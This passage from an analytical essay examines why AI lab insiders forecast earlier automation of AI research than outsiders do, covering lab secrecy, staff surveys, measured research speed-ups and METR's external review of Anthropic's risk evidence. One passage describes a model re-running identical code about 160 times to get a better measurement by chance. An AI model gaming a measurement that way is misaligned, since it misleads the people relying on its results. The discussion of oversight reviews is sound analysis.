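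This cannot account for the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050, which dates from the spring of 2026 and is 22 years later than Clark's date of 2028. Even ignoring that the panel forecast a broader milestone, if a three-month head start explained the whole gap, the panel's median would have had to move to 2028 by August. "What the forecasting record shows" covers how far outsiders' forecasts have moved.

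A lead of a few months can explain a temporary gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts. After a breakthrough, insiders may suddenly move their forecasts earlier, sometimes by many years, with outsiders catching up soon after the release. But such a short lead cannot explain why insiders' forecasts would stay earlier through one release after another. Private information could explain that only if insiders knew things that take years to become public, or never do.

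## What insiders know besides the newest model

When a lab releases a model, outsiders learn only part of what its staff know. Staff may also know how much AI has sped up their own research, which training methods have failed, and how much computing power the next model will get. Some of these facts stay private for years. If they point towards early automation, insiders know much more than a three-month head start on models would tell them.

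### Facts that a release does not reveal

Evidence about how fast AI will improve can move a distant date much further than evidence about how capable it is now.

| What insiders know | What it mostly tells a forecaster | When outsiders find out |
|---|---|---|
| How a model still in training is turning out | Current ability | Usually within months |
| Scores on the lab's private tests | Current ability | At release or in a later report, if at all |
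| How much AI speeds up the lab's research | Speed of improvement | Within months for the figures a company publishes, otherwise perhaps never |
| A training method that works | Speed of improvement | When a product or paper reveals it, which took about ten months for o1 |
| A training method that failed | Speed of improvement | Often never |
| Plans for computing power | Speed of improvement | Quickly for total spending, rarely for how much each project gets |

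Private tests add less to insiders' knowledge than one might expect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, describes two internal sets of AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set. It scored 0.613 on the other, which includes scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The company had taken any score below 0.6 to mean that a model was not equal to an entry-level researcher. Outsiders could read these results in the same month that Anthropic released the model. By August, models had reached the limits of the company's best task-based tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so insiders could learn little more from those tests than anyone else could.

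Results about training methods can stay private for longer. Buck and Anders point out that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. Knowing them would have helped outsiders predict progress.

Another of their examples was a reason to expect slower progress. OpenAI's staff probably learned long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough to produce the massive gains that some public scenarios had relied on.

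Suppose AI research will be automated in 2030 if a certain method works and in 2040 if it fails. Outsiders who give the method a 50% chance of working will have an average date of 2035. Staff who know that it failed should say 2040, and their forecast will stay five years later than the outsiders' for as long as the failure is secret. Companies have little reason to announce failures, so this gap could easily last through several releases. But knowing about failures would make insiders' forecasts later, so it doesn't explain why their forecasts are earlier.

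Knowing a lab's plans for computing power can lead insiders to expect faster or slower progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Staff who knew about that investment had a reason to expect a better model before anyone had trained it. They would also be the first to know if a data centre was late.

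### First-hand experience of fast progress

Some insiders attribute their confidence partly to having watched AI improve, which the table doesn't capture. Participant 10, a former lab researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed, put much of the difference between labs and universities down to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". The researcher said people inside the labs remember what models were like two and four years ago, as well as the arguments for why progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false".

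Most of that history is public. Anyone can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026, or look up old predictions that deep learning would soon stop improving. An outsider who does so has the same facts as Participant 10, but may feel less strongly about them.

But lab staff also see obstacles that never become public. A training run keeps crashing, or a model refuses to learn some skill, and a few months later a team has fixed it. Outsiders see only the finished model. In an invented example, a researcher has watched nine of the last ten serious obstacles fall within a year. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives the next one this chance of falling within a year:

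(9 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 83%

An outsider with no record of past progress would start from 50%. The researcher's extra confidence is based on real evidence about the speed of progress, and no release would reveal that evidence. However, 83% is too high if the next obstacle is harder than the previous ten, which is likely if researchers solve the easy problems first. Choosing good research questions may be one of the harder problems.

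First-hand experience also hasn't made insiders reliable forecasters of their own field. Buck and Anders recall that ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it, and that DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than many employees of American labs had expected. The four former lab researchers in the interviews still had their first-hand experience after leaving, yet their views were mixed, which is weak evidence that such experience isn't decisive.

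The two groups also work in places that reward different opinions. Current lab researchers said their leaders encourage discussion of AI improving itself. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a PhD student said anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants at the labs said strong believers tend to leave academia to join the labs. More sceptical participants said labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Field and colleagues conclude that the groups differ partly in how they weigh evidence.

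CSET found a similar split over facts that both sides accept. Some observers see the growing use of AI inside labs as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. First-hand experience therefore seems to involve a little private information and a large difference in how people interpret public information.

### What inside access is worth

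Buck Shlegeris has tried to quantify how useful everything a lab employee learns is. In a thought experiment, he compares having a job at a frontier lab, with all the private information that comes with it, to having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. He asks how large *n* would have to be for the two to be equally useful in helping AI go well. His median guess in spring 2026 was 2.5 months, and he says the lab employees he asked gave a similar figure on average.

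The crystal ball would show him more than published papers. He talks to lab researchers all the time, and he counts rumours in his estimate as information he would have anyway, so someone who relies on news reports would gain more from joining a lab. The estimate also leaves out the practical benefit of doing one's own research with the newest models.

Shlegeris ranks three kinds of inside information by their value for safety work:

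1. *Safety practice and company attitudes.* Employees know much more about how companies train models to behave well, which problems come up, and how colleagues respond to them. He gives the example of character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of such information, though others say it made little difference.
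2. *Model capabilities.* Employees try models early, but he thinks this advantage has become small because companies now publish results and release models quickly.
3. *Algorithms and architecture.* He thinks companies have few important technical secrets, partly because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less computing power and worse data.

For forecasting, this ranking is probably in the wrong order. The details of character training are little help in predicting when AI will do research, while a new training method could change the date by years. Shlegeris himself says the Chinchilla laws would have been useful for predicting progress. So 2.5 months could be too low for forecasting, because technical secrets count for little in it, or too high, because much of the value he counts is unrelated to timing.

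His evidence that labs have few secrets is also open to doubt. Open-weight developers often rely on distillation, as he acknowledges, so they can match a model's abilities without knowing how its makers produced them. They also concentrate on coding and agentic tasks, and may be further behind on other tasks. But closed labs could owe most of their lead to computing power and little to secret methods. Even character training may be less secret than his ranking suggests, since OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave and Anthropic has written about its models' characters.

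Insiders can also run experiments. An employee who doubts a result can change one setting and try again, or ask the person who ran the original experiment, and may learn more from that than from reading every document in the company. But working inside a lab can make people worse informed in some ways. Staff who are sure that their own method is best may ignore outside research that favors a different one.

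An average of 2.5 months is compatible with some facts staying secret for much longer. Suppose each kind of evidence *j* accounts for a share *f* of the movement in an outsider's forecast (strictly, of the variance of its revisions), and that insiders get it *m* months early. If the kinds are independent and new evidence arrives steadily, the crystal ball that produces a forecast gap of the same typical size looks ahead by:

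n = Σ f_j × m_j

The shares and lead times below are invented.

| Evidence | Share of forecast movement | Insiders' lead | Contribution to *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own new models | 30% | 3 months | 0.9 months |
| AI's effect on the lab's research speed | 10% | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| Training methods that worked or failed | 10% | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Everything else, including rival labs and public research | 50% | None | 0 |
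| Total | 100% | | 2.7 months |

In this example, seeing models early provides only a third of the insiders' advantage, so the premise that it is their main private evidence would be false. The total advantage is still less than three months. If yearly forecast revisions have a standard deviation of five years, which is the high estimate from researchers' surveys, a lead of 2.7 months would typically produce a gap of about 2.4 years in forecasts. To be a full year ahead overall, insiders would need to learn their half of the evidence two years early on average.

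Most secrets also belong to only one company. Shlegeris thinks little information is widely known across the frontier labs without being public. If OpenAI and Anthropic have different secrets, those secrets can explain why insiders at both expect early automation only if each company separately found strong evidence for it. That is less likely than one of them finding it, unless both have measured the same thing. The most plausible candidate is AI's effect on research speed, because every lab can measure it on its own staff.

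### How much AI speeds up research inside labs

A measured rise in research speed can move a forecast much further than another good benchmark score. If automating AI research would take *W* years at the old pace, and research permanently becomes *s* times faster, the wait becomes:

new wait = W / s

If an outsider expects automated AI research in 14 years, a model that is three months ahead of schedule brings that date forward by three months. A 50% increase in research speed brings it forward by 4.7 years, and a doubling by seven years. This is the best case for the view that insiders know something important that a new model doesn't reveal. The effect is smaller for an outsider who already expected AI to speed up research, or who thinks the missing ability requires a new idea that faster experiments won't produce.

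In February 2026, Anthropic had little evidence of such a change. One of its measures of progress was how much more computing power an old model would have needed to match a new one. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year. But in a survey, 16 technical employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. None of them thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one before it.

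So when Altman announced OpenAI's target in October 2025, the lab that later published the most detailed figures had not clearly measured a speed-up. OpenAI may have had better evidence, but an early forecast from that period was more likely based on an expected speed-up than a measured one.

The evidence grew stronger in June, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave figures the company had not reported before. It argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

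| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| Average speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
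| How often the model chose a better next step than the researcher | 51% for the best model of November 2025 | 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

These figures measure parts of the work, and some overstate the benefit. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code is almost certainly larger than the gain in productivity. In the speed-up test, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The test has a fixed goal and a clear score, so it doesn't show whether a model can choose a goal.

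The last row is the most relevant to research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and showed models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Because the test only used moments where the researcher had done poorly, 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51% in five months is more informative, because both models were given the same test.

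Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Yet as of June, it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. The two findings are consistent if that pace depends only partly on employees' own work. If that work took up less than two-thirds of the total time, making it four times faster would not double the overall pace.

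An insider could see that research was not moving four times faster, but an outsider who saw only the poll might conclude that it was. Better access would have led to a later forecast in this case, although even a 50% speed-up would be important news to someone who expected none.

Anthropic chose which figures to publish, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* notes that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. But METR's autumn assessment, which drew on confidential evidence, also found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

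By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, records no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. So the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how fast a lab is improving.

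A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI building a successor on its own.

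Both statements could be true. The October finding compares recent progress with the lab's earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu's remark implies a comparison with what the lab would have achieved without AI. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could do a growing share of the work and only keep progress steady. Only a rise above the old trend would justify dividing the remaining wait by a larger *s*. Something may also have changed at the lab between the two statements, but an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

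Insiders at different labs therefore had different evidence about research speed in late 2026. An Anthropic employee had a good reason to forecast automated AI research sooner than before, but a Google DeepMind employee who trusted the October figures did not.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

METR's work on the February *Risk Report* gives a rare view of what private evidence added. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too capable for most of the automated tests. In the survey, employees said whether three months of modest improvements to the tools around the model could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher.

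METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on several confidential sources. Anthropic shared an internal review of its report, some results from its monitoring for faster research, and the survey questions, and it described its follow-up conversations with employees. In correspondence, METR also received scores on a capability index, an analysis of how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. From an earlier review, METR already had answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from another report.

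METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the published evidence did not establish this. The lowest estimate employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, which may have encouraged them to understate its abilities.

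Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that the follow-ups had strongly pressured anyone, though it had only summaries of them. Based on its earlier controlled trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps their own work.

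METR's other main objection was to the threshold itself, because research could speed up enormously before AI automates all of it. If AI ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the direction, progress could be far faster even though the survey's answer would still be no. METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of AI research.

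For this model, the confidential evidence pointed towards slower automation. METR treated the usage analysis, index scores and examples of mistakes as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. But it still thought it needed evidence from outside the company to settle the question, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

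### How private evidence reaches outsiders

Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. The August edition covered events until a month before publication. If future editions do the same, a fact that emerges at a random time will reach readers after an average of 2.5 months with quarterly reports, or four months with half-yearly ones. A fact that just misses the cut-off for a half-yearly report would take about seven months. thezvi was impressed by how much Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in the August edition, provided that it had not left out the worst. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

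The law also requires some disclosure, but mostly to governments. California's SB 53 requires companies to send confidential reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice also call for reports on internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format for all three and recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Regulators would then learn about such a model before its public release, although public summaries would omit some security details.

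Outside assessors can see more than the public and then publish their conclusions. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of its early 2026 exercise with four companies' internal models. The companies also shared private information about trends in the pace of progress, but had no right to approve the final report. METR also drew on an exercise, initiated by an Anthropic employee, in which an embedded team tested a company's defences.

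The companies could still limit what outsiders learned. Any of them could have left the project without public notice before approving the use of its private information. They could also redact that information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that, because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a forecaster could not use the report to tell which lab was furthest ahead.

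Even a heavily redacted report can give outside readers much of an insider's advantage if they trust the assessor, as Davidson trusted METR after its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Readers who don't trust METR's judgement would need to see the evidence, which the company can keep private indefinitely.

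## What staff on different teams can see

In early 2024, an OpenAI employee could easily have known little more than a newspaper reader about o1, the company's most important project. OpenAI developed o1 under a system called "tenting", in which only approved staff may learn about a project. The Decoder reports that colleagues without clearance could not discuss o1 with the people working on it. One person recalled that "you either had everything or nothing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times story. OpenAI later gave more people access to the parts of projects they needed.

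Knowing that o1's training method worked could have justified forecasting a much earlier date for automated AI research, but many OpenAI employees may not have known this for most of the roughly ten months that the method stayed secret.

### Who learns what, and when

| Group | What they usually see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Results and plans from across the company, often in summary | Throughout training |
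| The team training a model | Early signs of ability, failed runs and snapshots | From the start of the run |
| Technical staff who use the model | How it performs on their own work | From wide internal use |
| Other employees | What the company announces internally | Varies, sometimes after the press |
| Former employees | What they learned before leaving, plus what friends tell them | Increasingly out of date |

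The training team can learn what a new model can do well before other staff. In its February 2026 inventory of models, Anthropic listed several that it used only internally, for narrow purposes such as producing training data, and said none of them was more capable than Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview, which staff started using that month, had already shown signs during training of very strong abilities. An employee who relied on the inventory would have missed the company's best evidence of how capable its internal models had become.

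People outside the technical teams may learn even less. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer who helped launch its coding agent Codex, said the company divided information among Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, according to Gizmodo. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* reports that the press regularly broke news that OpenAI had not yet announced to its own staff. Employees could have learned that news from the same articles as outsiders.

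Some outsiders may see a model before most employees do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies about their internal deployments. One company said outside safety testers finished before broad internal deployment, and another said they finished afterwards. Two companies let staff use versions without safeguards only for a limited time, and only if they applied with a legitimate research need, so most employees there might never see everything the model can do in biology or hacking.

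Anthropic appears to be fairly open with its staff, at least about risk. It let its technical employees read the passages it withheld from the public versions of its pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025) and its report on Opus 4.6. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees receive each complete risk report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted one. The redactions can cover training methods, which may be the most useful part for a forecaster.

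Employees who can read about a model can't necessarily use it. Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 heavily in the summer of 2026, but thezvi reports that the company did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, even internally. Little is known about how Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI divide such access among their staff.

### What employees know about rival labs

Even an employee with full access sees only one company's secrets. An Anthropic engineer learns about a breakthrough at OpenAI from an announcement or a rumour, much as outsiders do. If four labs were equally likely to make the discovery that leads to automated research, an employee at one of them would have a one-in-four chance of working at the lab that made it, and a smaller chance of being on the team responsible.

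Rumours help staff learn about other labs. Buck Shlegeris and Anders write that some labs are good at tracking gossip about competitors, and Shlegeris often hears about one lab from friends at another. But gossip that reaches well-connected outsiders like him also reduces insiders' advantage over them.

Insiders can also be wrong about how much their rivals know. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in writing. Shlegeris has heard that the company wrongly assumed the other labs already knew about it. Staff who shared that assumption would have underestimated their company's lead.

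The quality of DeepSeek-V3 surprised many employees of American labs, whose jobs had given them no early access to a rival's model.

ChatGPT's success surprised its makers, who had full access to it, and outsiders such as Shlegeris, who had already talked to similar chatbots. Using these chatbots early did not help them predict how the public would react. Similarly, someone who knows exactly what an internal model can do may still misjudge how much it will change the way researchers work.

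### Anthropic's staff surveys

If private evidence were enough to determine when AI will automate research, people with the same access should give similar answers. A rough test is possible because Anthropic has asked its staff an easier question, whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer (L4 at the company).

For its survey on Opus 4.6, which METR later reviewed, Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance as well as research. Some of the use these people reported was of earlier snapshots of the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people.

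| | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| First answers that the model was already a replacement, or had at least an even chance of becoming one within three months | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Follow-up | Anthropic contacted those five | None |
| Final result | 15 put the chance below 50%, and one never answered directly | One thought it was already a replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance |

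Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, yet about the same share of staff gave an optimistic first answer. The answers may therefore have depended more on how each person understood the question than on what the model could do, but the samples are too small to be sure. Even if Anthropic had chosen its 18 respondents at random, five optimistic answers would be consistent with anywhere from about 12% to 51% of its technical staff being optimistic. Employees may also have raised their standards for a junior researcher as the models improved.

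The follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey suggests that wording was part of the problem. Anthropic said the optimists either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It suspected that a similar conversation about Mythos Preview would have lowered those numbers too, but did not hold one.

However, METR points out that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 may have imagined too hard a threshold, but nobody asked them to reconsider. The follow-up could only reduce the number of higher-risk answers, so the near-agreement at the end is weak evidence that staff really agreed.

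The form also hid disagreement among the pessimists, because its lowest option covered every probability below 50%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage. It also asked Anthropic to describe each respondent's access to the model and how long they had it. Without that information, it is hard to know whether respondents who disagreed had seen the same evidence.

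Anthropic employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that variation is probably real, since a model can help with one job much more than another. An engineer whose output has risen eightfold and one whose output has risen 30% could easily draw very different conclusions about when AI will automate research.

The same model can also seem much more capable on one task than on another. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made a piece of code run 399 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up on that test with 40 hours of skilled human work. But in an ordinary working session, the model finished optimising some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which re-ran identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. An employee who saw only the test result might expect automated research soon,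 while one who watched the session might doubt the model's scientific judgement.

Disagreement among insiders shows that using the current model isn't enough to settle the question, but it doesn't prove that their access is worthless. Private evidence could make everyone's forecast five years earlier and leave the forecasts as far apart as before. A better test would be to ask the same people for a date before and after they join a lab or a secret project.

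### If only a few people have the decisive evidence

The surveyed employees knew the current model well, but the decisive evidence might be about the next one. A small training team and a few executives could know that a new method works while most of their colleagues have never heard of it. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 makes this a serious possibility, and pooling all lab employees in one survey could easily hide the difference in what they know.

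Suppose that a fraction *q* of a lab's staff have evidence that brings their forecast forward by *g* years, and that everyone else forecasts as outsiders do. Then:

shift in the average forecast = q × g

chance that a random sample of n employees includes none of them = (1 − q)^n

If 5% of staff have evidence that shifts their forecasts by 14 years, the average forecast across all staff shifts by only 0.7 years, and the median would probably shift even less. A random sample of 16 employees would have a 44% chance of including nobody with the evidence. For a sample of seven, the number of current lab researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, the chance is 70%. So a survey that found little difference between the forecasts of lab employees and outsiders would not rule out that a few people at the top have decisive evidence.

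But closely held secrets also don't explain ordinary staff's optimism well. Most of those seven researchers saw a clear path to AI that contributes meaningfully to building frontier models. Even if one lab researcher in five had decisive private evidence, the chance that at least four of seven randomly chosen researchers had it would be about 3%. The interviewees were not a random sample, but most probably had other reasons for their confidence, such as their daily work with the models.

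Employees may also have trusted their leaders. An executive who has seen a striking result can speak confidently about automated research without revealing the result, and those who trust the executive may forecast an earlier date. A secret result could therefore affect the forecasts of many people who don't know about it, and an executive's mistake could spread in the same way.

The earliest dates come from leaders, which is consistent with leaders seeing the best evidence. But leaders also disagree with each other. Anthropic's official prediction is early 2027, at least a year before the date by which Clark, one of its founders, gives even odds, although the two forecasts are for slightly different milestones.

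In the best-documented case, the company was officially less optimistic than some of its staff. After speaking to employees and observing their research, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety policy, concluded that Mythos Preview did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Yet five of the 18 surveyed employees thought it could already replace a junior researcher or engineer, or had an even chance of being able to within three months.

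The officer may have had better information, since employees mainly saw their own work. But the officer and the employees were answering different questions, and Anthropic had a reason to be cautious about announcing that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research. Under its July 2026 policy, the company must then get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers the model.

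Shlegeris's estimates offer a rough limit on how much more an executive knows. He thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. He also values an employee's private information at 2.5 months of foresight. If foresight adds up in proportion to information, the chief executive is less than five months ahead of the outsider:

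2.5 months ÷ 0.5 = 5 months

If yearly forecast revisions have a standard deviation of five years, a five-month lead would typically produce a gap of about 3.2 years. The 14-year gap between OpenAI's target and the 2023 survey is more than four times as large. However, Shlegeris was judging how useful information is for safety, and he has never seen what a chief executive sees. An executive who knew about a breakthrough as important as o1 could temporarily have a much larger advantage.

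## What the forecasting record shows

If insiders forecast earlier dates mainly because they use models early, outsiders should move to the insiders' dates within months, as each model reaches the public. Insiders should also do best on questions that resolve within their head start, because the model that settles the question may already exist inside their lab. People who leave a lab should lose their advantage within months, once the last unreleased model they used has come out.

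### Eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest comparison is in Benjamin Todd's October 2026 *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who also makes forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, scored superforecasters, the public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies and himself against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who heard a leader say "in six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done well.

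| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
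| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd forecast faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. AI passed the FrontierMath score he forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

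Superforecasters may have done worst because they qualified by forecasting other subjects. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the main alternative route was a geopolitical forecasting site. Few quantities in world politics double every few months, so the caution that improves forecasts there can make forecasts about AI less accurate.

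The ranking has two weaknesses. Todd judged company leaders on their public statements and the other groups mostly on numerical survey answers, so the leaders never had to give a figure for FrontierMath. The questions also overlap a great deal, so many correct answers may reflect one correct assumption. AI progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who assumed the faster pace would last would have got most of the benchmarks roughly right.

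### How far outsiders have moved

One of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys shows how much early access to a model could improve a forecast. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, the institute reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. An OpenAI employee already using that model could have known that the panel's forecast for 2030 was about five years too late.

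The result is only a modest surprise. As a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, the set had just 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the previous four leading models had together solved three. The set also changes over time, which may be why Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025. But even a modest surprise can prove a long-range forecast wrong if the forecaster expected very slow progress. The insider's advantage on this question ended when the results were published.

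The best series of repeated forecasts about the automation of AI research comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group forecasts two milestones. An "automated coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

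| Date of forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April revision partly fits the head-start explanation. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes it to several things, including METR's tests of newly released models. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. Anthropic's staff could have drawn the same conclusion as soon as they started using the model. But some of the revision came from METR's re-estimate of the trend, which didn't depend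 on early access.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August the group expected only slightly earlier dates than before. Twelve weeks later, its members moved their forecasts much earlier, though no new model had prompted the change. In August, Lifland gave even odds of an automated coder by January 2030. In November, he expected the superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. His forecast moved at least two years earlier, assuming the researcher comes no earlier than the coder.

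The biggest single reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

This is the strongest evidence in the record that insiders had important information. An Anthropic employee who had seen the measurements in September had good reason to expect automated research to arrive years earlier than Lifland expected. But the decisive information was about the speed of research, not a new model.

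Unreleased models did help show that the speed-up was real. Anthropic's public models could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz argues that this explanation no longer fits once the newer internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

Suppose 24 months of work remain at the old pace. If the faster pace is permanent, the work would take about 14 months at 1.7 times the old speed, or 12.6 months at 1.9 times. Learning that the speedup is permanent would therefore bring the completion date forward by about ten months, while refining the estimate of its size from 1.7 to 1.9 would bring the date forward by only another six weeks.

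Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least a 1.5-times speed-up in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. He was surprised that so many people were surprised, since the companies had long warned that automation was close. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So outsiders had partly lacked evidence and partly not believed what insiders told them.

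People with access to the evidence also found it hard to interpret. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), an outsider, concluded from the public version of METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

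The broader expert panel's forecasts haven't moved as the head-start explanation's first prediction requires, though the AI Futures Project's forecasts partly support that prediction. By early 2026, outsiders had probably caught up with what OpenAI's staff knew about models when the company set its March 2028 target. Yet the panel's median forecast for AGI, a broader milestone than OpenAI's target, was still 2050 that spring.

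That small group now gives earlier dates than some insiders. Its members expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, whereas Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, gave only a 30% chance of AI R&D with no human involved by the end of that year. The milestones differ slightly, and Clark may have changed his mind since. But early access cannot explain why an outsider gives an earlier date than an insider.

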